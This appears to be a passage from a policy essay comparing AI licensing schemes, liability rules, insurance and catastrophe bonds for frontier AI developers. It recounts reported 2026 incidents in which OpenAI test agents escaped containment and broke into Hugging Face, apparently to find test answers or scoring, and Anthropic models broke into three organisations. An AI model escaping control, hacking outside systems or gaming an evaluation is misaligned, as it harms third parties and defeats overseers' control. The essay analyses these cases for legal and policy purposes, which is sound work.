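According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant partly to stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. This is close to one of Russell's unacceptable behaviours, breaking into other computers. Nearly everything the scientists wrote also included outside audits. But the pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also choose and pay the auditors. An auditor who finds something alarming can tell the board, but the published commitments don't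 give anyone the power to stop a release.

### How the schemes measure up

| | Published criteria | Burden of proof | Independent review | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing system | Yes, mainly about content | On the provider, before launch | By the regulator, which answers to the government | None in the Measures themselves |
| EU duty to notify | Yes, a compute threshold and listed duties | On the developer to manage risks, but not to win approval | By the Commission or its experts, and by outside evaluators under the voluntary code | Yes, to the EU's courts |
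| US voluntary framework | No | On nobody, officially | By government testers | No, because the order creates no enforceable rights |
| US export controls on Anthropic | No | In practice on Anthropic, after release | By government testers, after the order | Very limited |
| White House Accord | Minimum standards due in January 2027, set internally | On nobody | By auditors the companies hire | None needed, because nobody can refuse a release |

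The EU does best on openness and fair procedure, and only China routinely makes companies prove something before launch. The scientists considered it most important that companies be required to show a frontier model is safe from catastrophic misuse or loss of control before anyone can use it, and neither the EU nor China requires this.

The speed of the American cases is mildly encouraging for supporters of licensing. OpenAI's public release came 13 days after its limited one, and Anthropic's models were back within three weeks, including the time it took to build and test a new safeguard. A standard drug review takes ten months. OpenAI helped by sending technical staff to Washington to answer questions. But the officials were looking mainly at hacking, which is relatively easy to test because an attack on a computer either works or fails. Nobody can safely test a pandemic virus that way,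 so a review that covered all the dangers on the scientists' list would probably take longer.

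## How would liability make developers more careful?

None of the government schemes of 2026 makes a developer compensate the people its model harms. Those people still have to seek compensation through the courts, but the prospect of paying damages can change what a company does long before anyone sues. Bengio has become more favorable to this idea, and *Growth of AI agents may spur more complex litigation* (Swift, 2025) quotes him as saying that lawsuits over AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could be "a good force" for disciplining developers.

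### A $50 million testing programme

Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of doing $10 billion of damage to outsiders, perhaps by shutting down a chain of hospitals. The expected harm is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million a year. A testing programme costing $50 million a year would cut the chance to 0.4% and the expected harm to $40 million. The programme is worth having because it prevents $60 million of expected harm for $50 million.

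Whether the developer runs it depends on who pays for the damage. The table gives the developer's expected yearly cost, assuming it could pay $10 billion and that victims sue and win whenever the rule entitles them to.

| Rule | Cost without the programme | Cost with the programme | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $50m | Skip it |
| Strict liability | $100m | $90m ($50m for testing, $40m for remaining harm) | Run it |
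| Negligence, if the court thinks reasonable care required the programme | $100m | $50m | Run it |
| Negligence, if the court doesn't think so | $0 | $50m | Skip it |

Without liability, the company would be spending $50 million to protect strangers. It might still do so, for its reputation or because its staff care, but a rival that didn't would have $50 million more to spend on chips.

Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm, so any harm the programme prevents saves the company money as well as benefiting society. No court has to decide whether the programme was reasonable.

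Under negligence, that decision is crucial. American courts sometimes weigh the cost of a precaution against the loss it could prevent. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats didn't have one either, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. The judge, Learned Hand, later turned this reasoning into a formula that requires a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the loss (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). In the example, B is $50 million, and the programme reduces P by 0.6 percentage points, which lowers the expected loss by $60 million. A court with those figures should find that a developer who skipped the programme was careless.

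Negligence then gives the developer a bigger reason to run the programme than strict liability does. The programme saves it $50 million instead of $10 million, because under negligence a careful company owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. The difference matters because valid claims often fail. Under strict liability, the programme stops paying for itself if victims recover less than about 83% of the damages due to them, compared with 50% under negligence.

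But a court will rarely have such neat figures, and it can't require a precaution it has never heard of. Suppose the developer's engineers think of a monitoring system that would cost another $10 million and cut the chance of disaster from 0.4% to 0.2%, preventing $20 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the company would buy it. Under negligence, it would have no financial reason to, unless it expected a court to learn of the idea and blame the company for ignoring it. This is probably the best argument for strict liability when a technology's makers know far more about it than anyone else.

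### What a claimant has to prove

Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached this duty, that the breach caused their harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

A duty of care is fairly easy to prove after a physical injury, but much harder when the harm is purely financial or emotional. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that talks to a child in a highly sexualised way and causes severe distress. Under existing negligence law, the child would probably have no claim, even if the developer had been careless. He wants courts to borrow from criminal law and the law on deliberate wrongs, so that developers have a duty to take care not to release an agent that acts in ways that would be illegal for a person.

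Breach is hard to prove because models are opaque and the developer holds most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan is less worried about this than many scholars. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, he thinks, the behaviour is so bad that the family will probably find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury. But finding that evidence costs money, which lowers the settlement a family can expect and may stop some families from suing. He describes a rule that would let a jury infer carelessness from such a malfunction, and a stronger version that would require the developer to prove it had been careful.

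Safety standards can help claimants too. According to Lawfare, courts often treat the violation of a safety law as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already carry legal force. Even if they do, a jury won't be able to tell from a general framework whether a company needed this particular $50 million programme. Norms about reasonable AI safety practices are still emerging, according to Axios.

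A claimant must prove that the developer's carelessness caused the accident, so a claim can fail even when the carelessness is obvious. In the example, the programme would have prevented 60% of the accidents. A hospital could therefore argue that the programme would more likely than not have prevented the accident it suffered, which would meet the usual standard of proof in American civil courts. If the programme prevented only 40% of accidents, every claimant who relied on the odds would lose, and the developer could skip even a cheap programme without having to compensate them. Detailed logs might show what went wrong in a particular case, but the developer decides what to log.

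A developer may also blame a criminal who misused its model. Kierans and colleagues think AI companies should have a responsibility similar to that of a nuclear plant's operator, who remains liable for harm done by third parties if the plant's security was inadequate. This is fair where the misuse was foreseeable and a safeguard would have stopped it, but a developer can't prevent every crime committed with a general-purpose tool.

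Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has stopped companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their own conduct didn't lead to the injury or that others share the responsibility, as the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains.

One company may train a model, a second adapt it to a particular job, and a third sell it to the public. If it harms someone, the victim could sue all three. Suppose the damage is $100 million and a jury assigns half the fault to the company that trained the model. In some American states, the victim could collect the full $100 million from that company, which would then have to pursue the others for their shares. In other states, the victim could collect only $50 million from it, and would lose the rest if the other two were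 bankrupt.

So far, the company that deals directly with the customer has sometimes had to pay. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. A Canadian tribunal ruled in 2024 that the airline was responsible for what its chatbot told him. An airline is well placed to correct its own fare rules, but it can do little about a dangerous ability that the original developer built into the model.

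Liability is harder to apply to models with open weights, because the original developer loses control of the model. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability wouldn't cover many open releases, because nobody sells anything, but negligence could. A plaintiff would have to argue that a careful company wouldn't have published the weights, or would have tested them more thoroughly first. A court would have to weigh that argument against the benefits of openness, including outside safety research.

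Finally, the damage has to be worth suing over. Weil says tort law works best when the harm is concentrated. It works well for a driver who hits a pedestrian, but badly for the pollution from that driver's car, because each person's share of the harm is too small. A model that made online fraud slightly easier could cost millions of people $20 each, and few would sue over that amount or be able to trace their loss to the model.

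### How strict is the scientists' standard?

Under the 2024 consensus paper's proposal, developers would be liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, which is close to a negligence standard. A developer that ran the $50 million programme would usually owe nothing for the accidents that still happened.

The paper's addition about unpredictable systems moves the standard somewhat closer to strict liability. A developer could still argue that no reasonable precaution would have helped, unless the court decided that not deploying the model was the reasonable precaution.

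### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, who teaches at Touro Law, would go further. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he proposed treating the training and deployment of advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. American law already imposes strict liability for some activities of this kind. A downstream company that did nothing abnormally dangerous would still be liable only for negligence.

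Weil wants developers to be "as cautious as I would be if I owned the world". If a company thought that releasing a model carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, he would want it to wait six months for better safety tools. Ordinary damages can't achieve this, because nobody could sue after an extinction and no company or insurer could pay for a million deaths.

His solution is punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's actual loss. If a model did limited damage but could have done far more, the developer would also pay for risking the larger disaster.

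Suppose the model in the $10 billion example also has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of killing a million people. That is an expected loss of ten lives a year, or $100 million at the roughly $10 million per life that American regulators use. The developer would never pay for the disaster itself, so a court would have to charge for the risk when the smaller accident happened. That accident has a 1% chance each year, so the court would add $100 million divided by 1%, or $10 billion, to the damages. The developer's expected liability would then be $200 million a year instead of $100 million. If the testing programme reduced both risks by 60%, it would cut that liability by $120 million a year.

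Weil would apply these extra damages mainly to accidents where the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one. An agent's escape from a test would be a good candidate, but a chatbot's mistake about an air fare would not.

Juries would have to estimate the risk of a disaster that never happened, with experts on each side disagreeing about it. They would ask what risk the developer should have seen when it trained and deployed the system, using the accident as evidence. Weil accepts that their estimates would be imperfect, but he thinks rough ones are good enough if they don't consistently err in one direction, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay on average.

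This defence works better for moderately unlikely disasters than for the extinction risk that Weil cares about. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 8,000 lives, or $80 billion at $10 million per life. If the accident that triggers the damages has only a 1% chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be $8 trillion to cover that expected loss, which no company could pay. Weil's method works only if small accidents are common enough to spread the charge over many cases.

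It would also require a large change in the law. Weil acknowledges that American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits how far they can exceed the victim's actual loss. The law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts would impose strict liability on AI makers, but he told Axios that liability for negligence can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

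Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability could deter useful releases. Suppose the developer expects its model to earn $70 million a year before safety costs, and the model also helps other people fix security flaws, which is worth $60 million to people who never pay the developer. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $90 million for testing and the remaining accidents, so it wouldn't release the model, even though the total benefit of $130 million exceeds that cost. Under negligence, it would pay only for the $50 million testing programme and would release the model.

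Without those outside benefits, though, a negligence rule would allow a release that costs society $20 million more than it is worth. The better rule therefore depends on how much good a model does for people who don't pay for it, and nobody can measure that reliably. Ramakrishnan's objection seems strongest for widely available tools and weaker for a model that a company is still testing, because outsiders get few immediate benefits from it.

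Weil accepts regulation, but he wants any new safety law to include a savings clause, which states that the law doesn't replace the right to sue. Without one, a judge might decide that following the official rules protected a company from lawsuits, even if the rules had missed an obvious danger.

### Lawsuits and new laws since 2025

Most of the lawsuits against AI developers so far have been about what chatbots say to their users. In August 2025, a family sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged a child's suicide. Ramakrishnan lists at least seven more suits filed against the company on a single day that November. A suit in December alleged that ChatGPT had supported a man's delusion that his mother was plotting to kill him, and that he then killed her. The argument for liability is based on harm to bystanders, and of these suits, the December one comes closest to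 that.

These suits haven't yet established what the law is. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a family's case against Character.AI, another chatbot company. The ruling was encouraging for claimants, but in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether they had been careless.

In June 2026, the state of Florida also sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of hiding serious risks from the public. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state claims negligence, strict liability and public nuisance together. Combining the claims is sensible when nobody knows which rule a court will apply.

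By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it. The company has denied wrongdoing in earlier cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*.

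Court cases can be very slow. In August 2025, an American jury found Tesla partly liable for a 2019 death involving its Autopilot driving system. Haykel calls it the first such verdict against the maker of a self-driving system over an Autopilot crash. Frontier developers replace their models much faster than that, so a verdict on a model may arrive long after the company has retired it. A company that expects to pay eventually still has a reason to be careful, but other developers learn very late what the courts require.

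Haykel discusses no-fault compensation as a faster way to help victims, who wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. But it would do little to improve safety unless riskier developers had to pay more into the compensation fund.

The European Union has chosen a form of strict liability for defective products. Its new product liability directive, which member states must put into effect by 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software and AI, according to *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*. Developers can't avoid liability by showing that they were careful, but claimants still have to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, courts can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely, which should help in cases involving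 opaque models. Only individuals can claim, not companies, and the directive doesn't cover free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in cases outside product liability, but the European Commission abandoned it in early 2025. Those cases still depend on each country's own law, which may be a particular problem for people harmed by a model that a company never put on the market.

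The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 US Senate bill that Congress hasn't passed, would let people sue AI developers in federal court under rules based on product liability. State legislators have concentrated on companion chatbots. California lets people sue over certain injuries from them, and bills in Michigan and Florida proposed similar rights for children. These laws and bills respond to harms that families say have already happened. They would do little for the hospital in the earlier example, which never used the model.

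### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models, including a powerful unreleased one. It had removed their usual safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

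About 700 agents took part in the intrusion over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face believed the agents were looking for the answers to a test, and said they had accessed five customer datasets. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without naming OpenAI, which took responsibility five days later. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations.

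On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

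OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It told Boone that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that the company also called most of the incidents minor. News reports the day after the state sued didn't mention any response from the company in court.

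California is suing under a law against unfair business practices and for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares, rather than for negligence. The state therefore doesn't need to be the victim. It alleges, among other things, that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it was testing its models under strict control. The consensus paper called for developers to be liable for false safety claims of this sort, although OpenAI made its claims to the public and not in a safety case for a regulator.

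Hugging Face is the obvious party to seek damages from OpenAI, but its chief executive said in August that he had no plans to sue. Shavell gave a low chance of a lawsuit as one reason to prefer rules set in advance. A non-profit organisation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, did sue OpenAI in September. It argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, and it cites AB 316 to stop the company from blaming the agents. It isn't seeking damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). To show that it was harmed, it says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing people about the incident. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

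If Hugging Face did sue, strict liability would make its case simple. OpenAI has said that its agents carried out the attack, so the argument would be about how much the attack cost. The cost of investigating and repairing a breach is probably small for a company as large as OpenAI. The punitive damages Weil proposes could be much larger, because agents escaping human control could have done far more harm. Under current law, Hugging Face would have to show malice or recklessness to get punitive damages.

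A negligence trial would be about OpenAI's precautions. The company could argue that it has to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, and that it didn't foresee this attack. If California can prove the warning signs it describes, they would count heavily against the second argument. OpenAI's point about other labs might help it show that its precautions were normal for the industry, but the tugboat's owners lost even though most tugboats had no radio receiver. Repeated escapes at several companies also make the next one easier to foresee.

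Hugging Face might still lose on the question of damage, because nobody was physically hurt and its losses were probably only financial. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty would help, because breaking into a company's computers is a crime when a person does it. Product liability probably wouldn't help, because OpenAI was using the models internally and hadn't sold them to anyone.

The scientists' standard would probably favour Hugging Face if California's account is right, because the harm would have been foreseeable and preventable. Their addition about unpredictable systems fits less well, because it covers harm from deploying such a system, and OpenAI would say that it was only running a test.

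The fines in California's case may put little financial pressure on OpenAI. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000. They would equal the cost of the $50 million testing programme only if the court found 10,000 violations by each defendant, though it might also count misleading statements to the public. The state is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and for an order making OpenAI change its practices. A judge who granted that order would have to decide what safe testing requires, and Russell said nobody could yet tell regulators that.

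## What if the damage is more than a developer can pay?

The $50 million testing programme was worth buying for a developer that could pay $10 billion in damages. If the developer has only $2 billion and its model shuts down the hospitals, the company goes bankrupt, the victims share the $2 billion, and they bear the other $8 billion themselves.

Under strict liability, this company's expected payment is 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million a year. The programme would reduce it to 0.4% of $2 billion, or $8 million. The company would save $12 million by spending $50 million, so it won't run the programme, even though the programme would prevent $60 million of expected harm a year. A negligence rule doesn't solve this, because a company that ran the programme would owe nothing but would save only $20 million, which is less than the $50 million it spent.

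Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the damages it might owe. In this example, the programme pays for itself only if the developer has at least $8.3 billion to lose under strict liability, or $5 billion under negligence.

### Who couldn't pay $20 billion?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI companies could survive a sudden bill of $20 billion, which he thinks is about the most cover any company can buy from commercial insurers. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Small developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. Their main assets were staff and intellectual property, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, but they might have raised the money if the disaster hadn't scared off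 investors.

Cristian Trout used to treat inability to pay as the industry's main problem, and was surprised to conclude that it wasn't. He now thinks the race for market share matters more. His gut feeling is that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident.

He may be right about accidents of that size, but the scientists fear much larger ones. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, gives estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States. No developer could pay for a disaster as costly as the pandemic.

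### Compulsory insurance

A law could require the developer to insure against the full $10 billion. If we ignore the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be $100 million a year without the programme and $40 million with it. The company would again save $60 million by spending $50 million, but only if the insurer can see the programme and set the premium accordingly.

| The $2 billion developer under strict liability | Yearly cost without the programme | Yearly cost with the programme | Cheaper choice |
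|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $20m | $58m | Skip it |
| Full insurance, with a premium that reflects the programme | $100m | $90m | Run it |
| Full insurance, with the same premium either way | $100m | $150m | Skip it |

A flat premium gets the victims paid, but it gives the company even less reason to be careful than having no insurance does, because being careful no longer saves it the $12 million. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can reduce it by requiring a deductible, though a company with $2 billion can't pay a very large one.

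The insurance would have to be compulsory, because the company wouldn't otherwise pay $100 million a year for protection against claims that cost it only $20 million. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that companies take less care when bankruptcy limits their losses. One of the studies also found that compulsory insurance can help.

### Bengio's call

Yoshua Bengio took up the idea in November 2025. The *Financial Times* headline was "Force AI firms to buy nuclear-style insurance", and according to the subheading, he urged governments to require cover for catastrophic outcomes.

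Bengio (2025) was milder that day in a social media post linking to the article. He wrote that liability insurance "could be an excellent market-based incentive" for safety and accountability, and called it "an option worth considering". He didn't mention making insurance compulsory in the post. Hersey (2025), in *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says*, reported him telling a London audience that governments must also regulate to make developers more open about how they manage risk.

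Still, this was more specific than anything he had told the Senate about liability in 2023.

### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s, private insurers wouldn't cover American nuclear power stations at a price the operators could afford, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the Act's layers of cover in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Each operator carries private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators pay into a second layer after the event, and the federal government backs both layers. The Act also caps liability at what Kierans and colleagues describe as the maximum insurance available to the industry.

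Europe's Paris Convention also provides compensation in layers. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), at least €700 million comes from private insurance, €500 million from the national level and €300 million from several states together.

Nuclear insurers also do some of a regulator's work. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and adjusts each premium based on what the inspectors find. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how a power company once ignored warnings from the industry's own safety institute. The institute then sent the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, which got the chief executive fired.

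Trout would copy much of this system for AI accidents that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable, so victims couldn't sue anyone else, such as a business that used the model. Insurers could then commit all their money to covering the developer. The law would also cap damages and require insurance up to the cap.

Bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a cap is less generous to the developer than it looks. Trout would set the cap well above what the company owns, but the exact level matters. If the cap in the hospital example were $5 billion, the victims would get $5 billion instead of $2 billion. But the company would still skip the programme, because it would reduce the premium by only $30 million.

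Under exclusive liability, a business that used a model recklessly could avoid paying, a disadvantage that Trout's short paper doesn't discuss. Exclusive liability seems better suited to an agent that escapes from a developer's test than to an accident in which a customer ignored clear warnings.

CSIS doubts that the nuclear model fits AI closely. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places, and an accident at one is a single local event, whereas a fault in a popular AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. This is a serious problem for anyone insuring those businesses. It is less serious for a scheme that covers only frontier developers, since there are fewer of them than reactors, but their insurer could still face thousands of claims at the same time.

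An AI scheme would also need to define exactly which disasters it covers. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion because the policies excluded acts of war. They settled in January 2024.

### Making rivals pay

Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes making the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt developer can't. Each rival's share would depend on how risky it is, which an official formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. American states already use a similar arrangement to protect the customers of failed insurance companies.

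In the hospital example, the developer would pay $2 billion and its rivals $8 billion. The testing programme would therefore save the developer $12 million a year in expected payments and its rivals $48 million. Together they would save $60 million, so they would benefit from sharing the $50 million cost.

That makes shared liability attractive in theory, because rivals know far more about AI than an insurer and would have a reason to watch each other. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and suggests an exemption from competition law to allow this. But a developer would have to let its competitors, or somebody they trust, inspect its work closely.

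The proposed formula is also weak because it bases each company's share on computing power or revenue, which better testing of its models wouldn't reduce. A careful company would therefore pay as much towards a rival's disaster as a careless one of the same size, and a large enough bill could bankrupt careful companies too.

### Making investors pay

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a high yearly return. If a disaster specified in the bond happened, the money would go towards paying for the damage and the investors would lose it.

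The bond has to define in advance what counts as a disaster. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying out after a measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would be faster, but the event might not coincide with real harm. An independent index of each developer's safety practices would set part of the price, so safer companies would pay less.

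The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and, because nobody knows the true risk, would want a return of five to seven times that, or 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, which is at most 5% of the damage in the hospital example. At the same multiple, covering the full $10 billion would cost the developer $500 million to $700 million a year, for an expected harm of $100 million.

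An AI disaster would probably also make technology shares fall, so investors would lose money on the bonds just when their other investments were doing badly. Hurricanes don't usually have this effect, which is part of the appeal of ordinary catastrophe bonds.

### Can insurers tell who is careful?

Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University think insurers will do little to make most AI systems safer. They base this on more than two decades of insurance against cyberattacks (*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025).

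Cyber insurers had little data, because companies didn't have to report most attacks. Ransomware claims rose unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020, so insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They mostly judged a customer's security from a long questionnaire, which missed important technical details, and feared that a more thorough inspection would drive the customer to a competitor. As a result, they set most premiums by revenue or industry, and companies often got no discount for better security. This matches the flat premium in the hospital example, under which the developer skips the programme.

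Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI risks to be even harder to price, because experts agree on few precautions and the victim of a cyberattack may never find out that an AI helped write the malicious code. They also warn that insurers may find it easier to reduce lawsuits than accidents. Cyber insurers, for example, have brought in lawyers soon after an attack to keep the investigation's findings out of court.

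Trout (2026) replied to them in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, though he finished the underlying research before joining. He accepts that insurers sometimes rely on lawyers rather than improve safety, and wants disclosure rules to stop this. But he thinks the lack of past losses matters less than it seems, because an insurer can cheaply attack a live AI model to see how it fails, which nobody can do with a reactor. Cyber insurers have also improved, and now scan customers' systems continuously and require precautions such as a second check when people log in.

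His best evidence comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, with very little data, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. That was roughly right, whereas the latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000 years.

This shows that insurers can price a rare disaster without a long record. But they could inspect the reactors, whereas they can test an AI model only if the developer lets them. A June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, found that restricted access to the strongest models left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Trout's 2025 article also found that insurers do badly with dangers they haven't thought of. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, and many then limited their terrorism cover or stopped offering it.

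Trout argues that even crude premiums would help, because a company would pay more as it deployed more AI. That would discourage reckless expansion, but it wouldn't give the developer in the example a reason to buy the testing programme, which is what the insurance was meant to do.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Both want better data on incidents, and Schwarcz accepted in earlier work that specialised insurers can reduce losses. Trout would like AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they won't, he would consider a law requiring catastrophe cover. The law would not let companies meet the requirement through a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive isn't independent enough to check the company's behaviour. Trout is describing a market that the industry or government would have to create, while Schwarcz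 and Wolff are mostly describing the existing one.

### What developers can buy

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. That is 3% of the damage in the hospital example. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds and was reportedly considering using investors' money for future settlements. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's insurance, said insurers didn't yet have enough capacity to cover frontier model providers.

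Since then, insurers have been preparing to withdraw from AI risks. In January 2026, standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies became available in the United States. More than 60 insurers have applied to use AI exclusions, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. W.R. Berkley's wording would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer might lose its cover merely for being accused of using AI. In July, the organisation that writes the standard wording confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

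These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, and some insurers may never apply them. AIG has said it has no current plans to. Specialist companies such as AIUC sell AI cover, but their limits reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated, because a market would develop as it did for cyberattacks. They may be right, but the cyber market took about 20 years to mature.

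A group that includes AIUC, Aon and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI has sketched a larger scheme modeled on Price-Anderson. It would combine about $500 million of private insurance with an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. Together, these could pay for the hospital disaster but not for another pandemic.

### After a catastrophe

The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine wrote in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* (2025), "If AI wipes out humanity, there will be no humans left to sue." Liability could also fail in a smaller disaster that left survivors but no working courts or solvent insurers.

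Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages to address this, charging the developer for the risk of greater damage when a smaller accident happens. Trout objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that suitable smaller accidents may be hard to find, and that companies may get better value from good lawyers than from safety work.

He would have the government charge developers a fee for each very large training run. The fee would depend on a regular survey asking experts and developers how likely various disasters are. To encourage honesty, people would earn money for answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

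The experts surveyed might answer honestly and still all be wrong about something that has never happened. Weil and Arnold reject a tax in advance for much the same reason. A rich company could also pay the fee and train a model that most of the experts thought was too dangerous.

### Can insurance replace a licence?

Shavell counted inability to pay as a reason for setting rules in advance, and the state of the insurance market strengthens that reason. If a disaster would bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance, the threat of a lawsuit adds little deterrence, so somebody needs the power to stop the project beforehand. Trout himself says that insurance can't fully replace regulation.

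Compulsory insurance would work much like a licence, because a developer that couldn't find an insurer couldn't legally operate. If a law had required $10 billion of cover in October 2025, when OpenAI reportedly had $300 million, it could have shut down frontier development at any company that couldn't insure itself. The government could have provided the missing cover to prevent this, but taxpayers would then have carried most of the risk, and officials would have had good reason to do their own inspections of the models.

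Officials would also have to check that a developer was insured before it started training or testing, because damage can happen during testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Checking for insurance is much easier than judging a safety case, which the insurer would do instead.

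## What would California's SB 1047 have required?

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to write a safety plan, test each model before using it, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would have made these judgements themselves, but California's attorney general could have sued them for making them carelessly. The bill would not have required anyone to get a licence or buy insurance.

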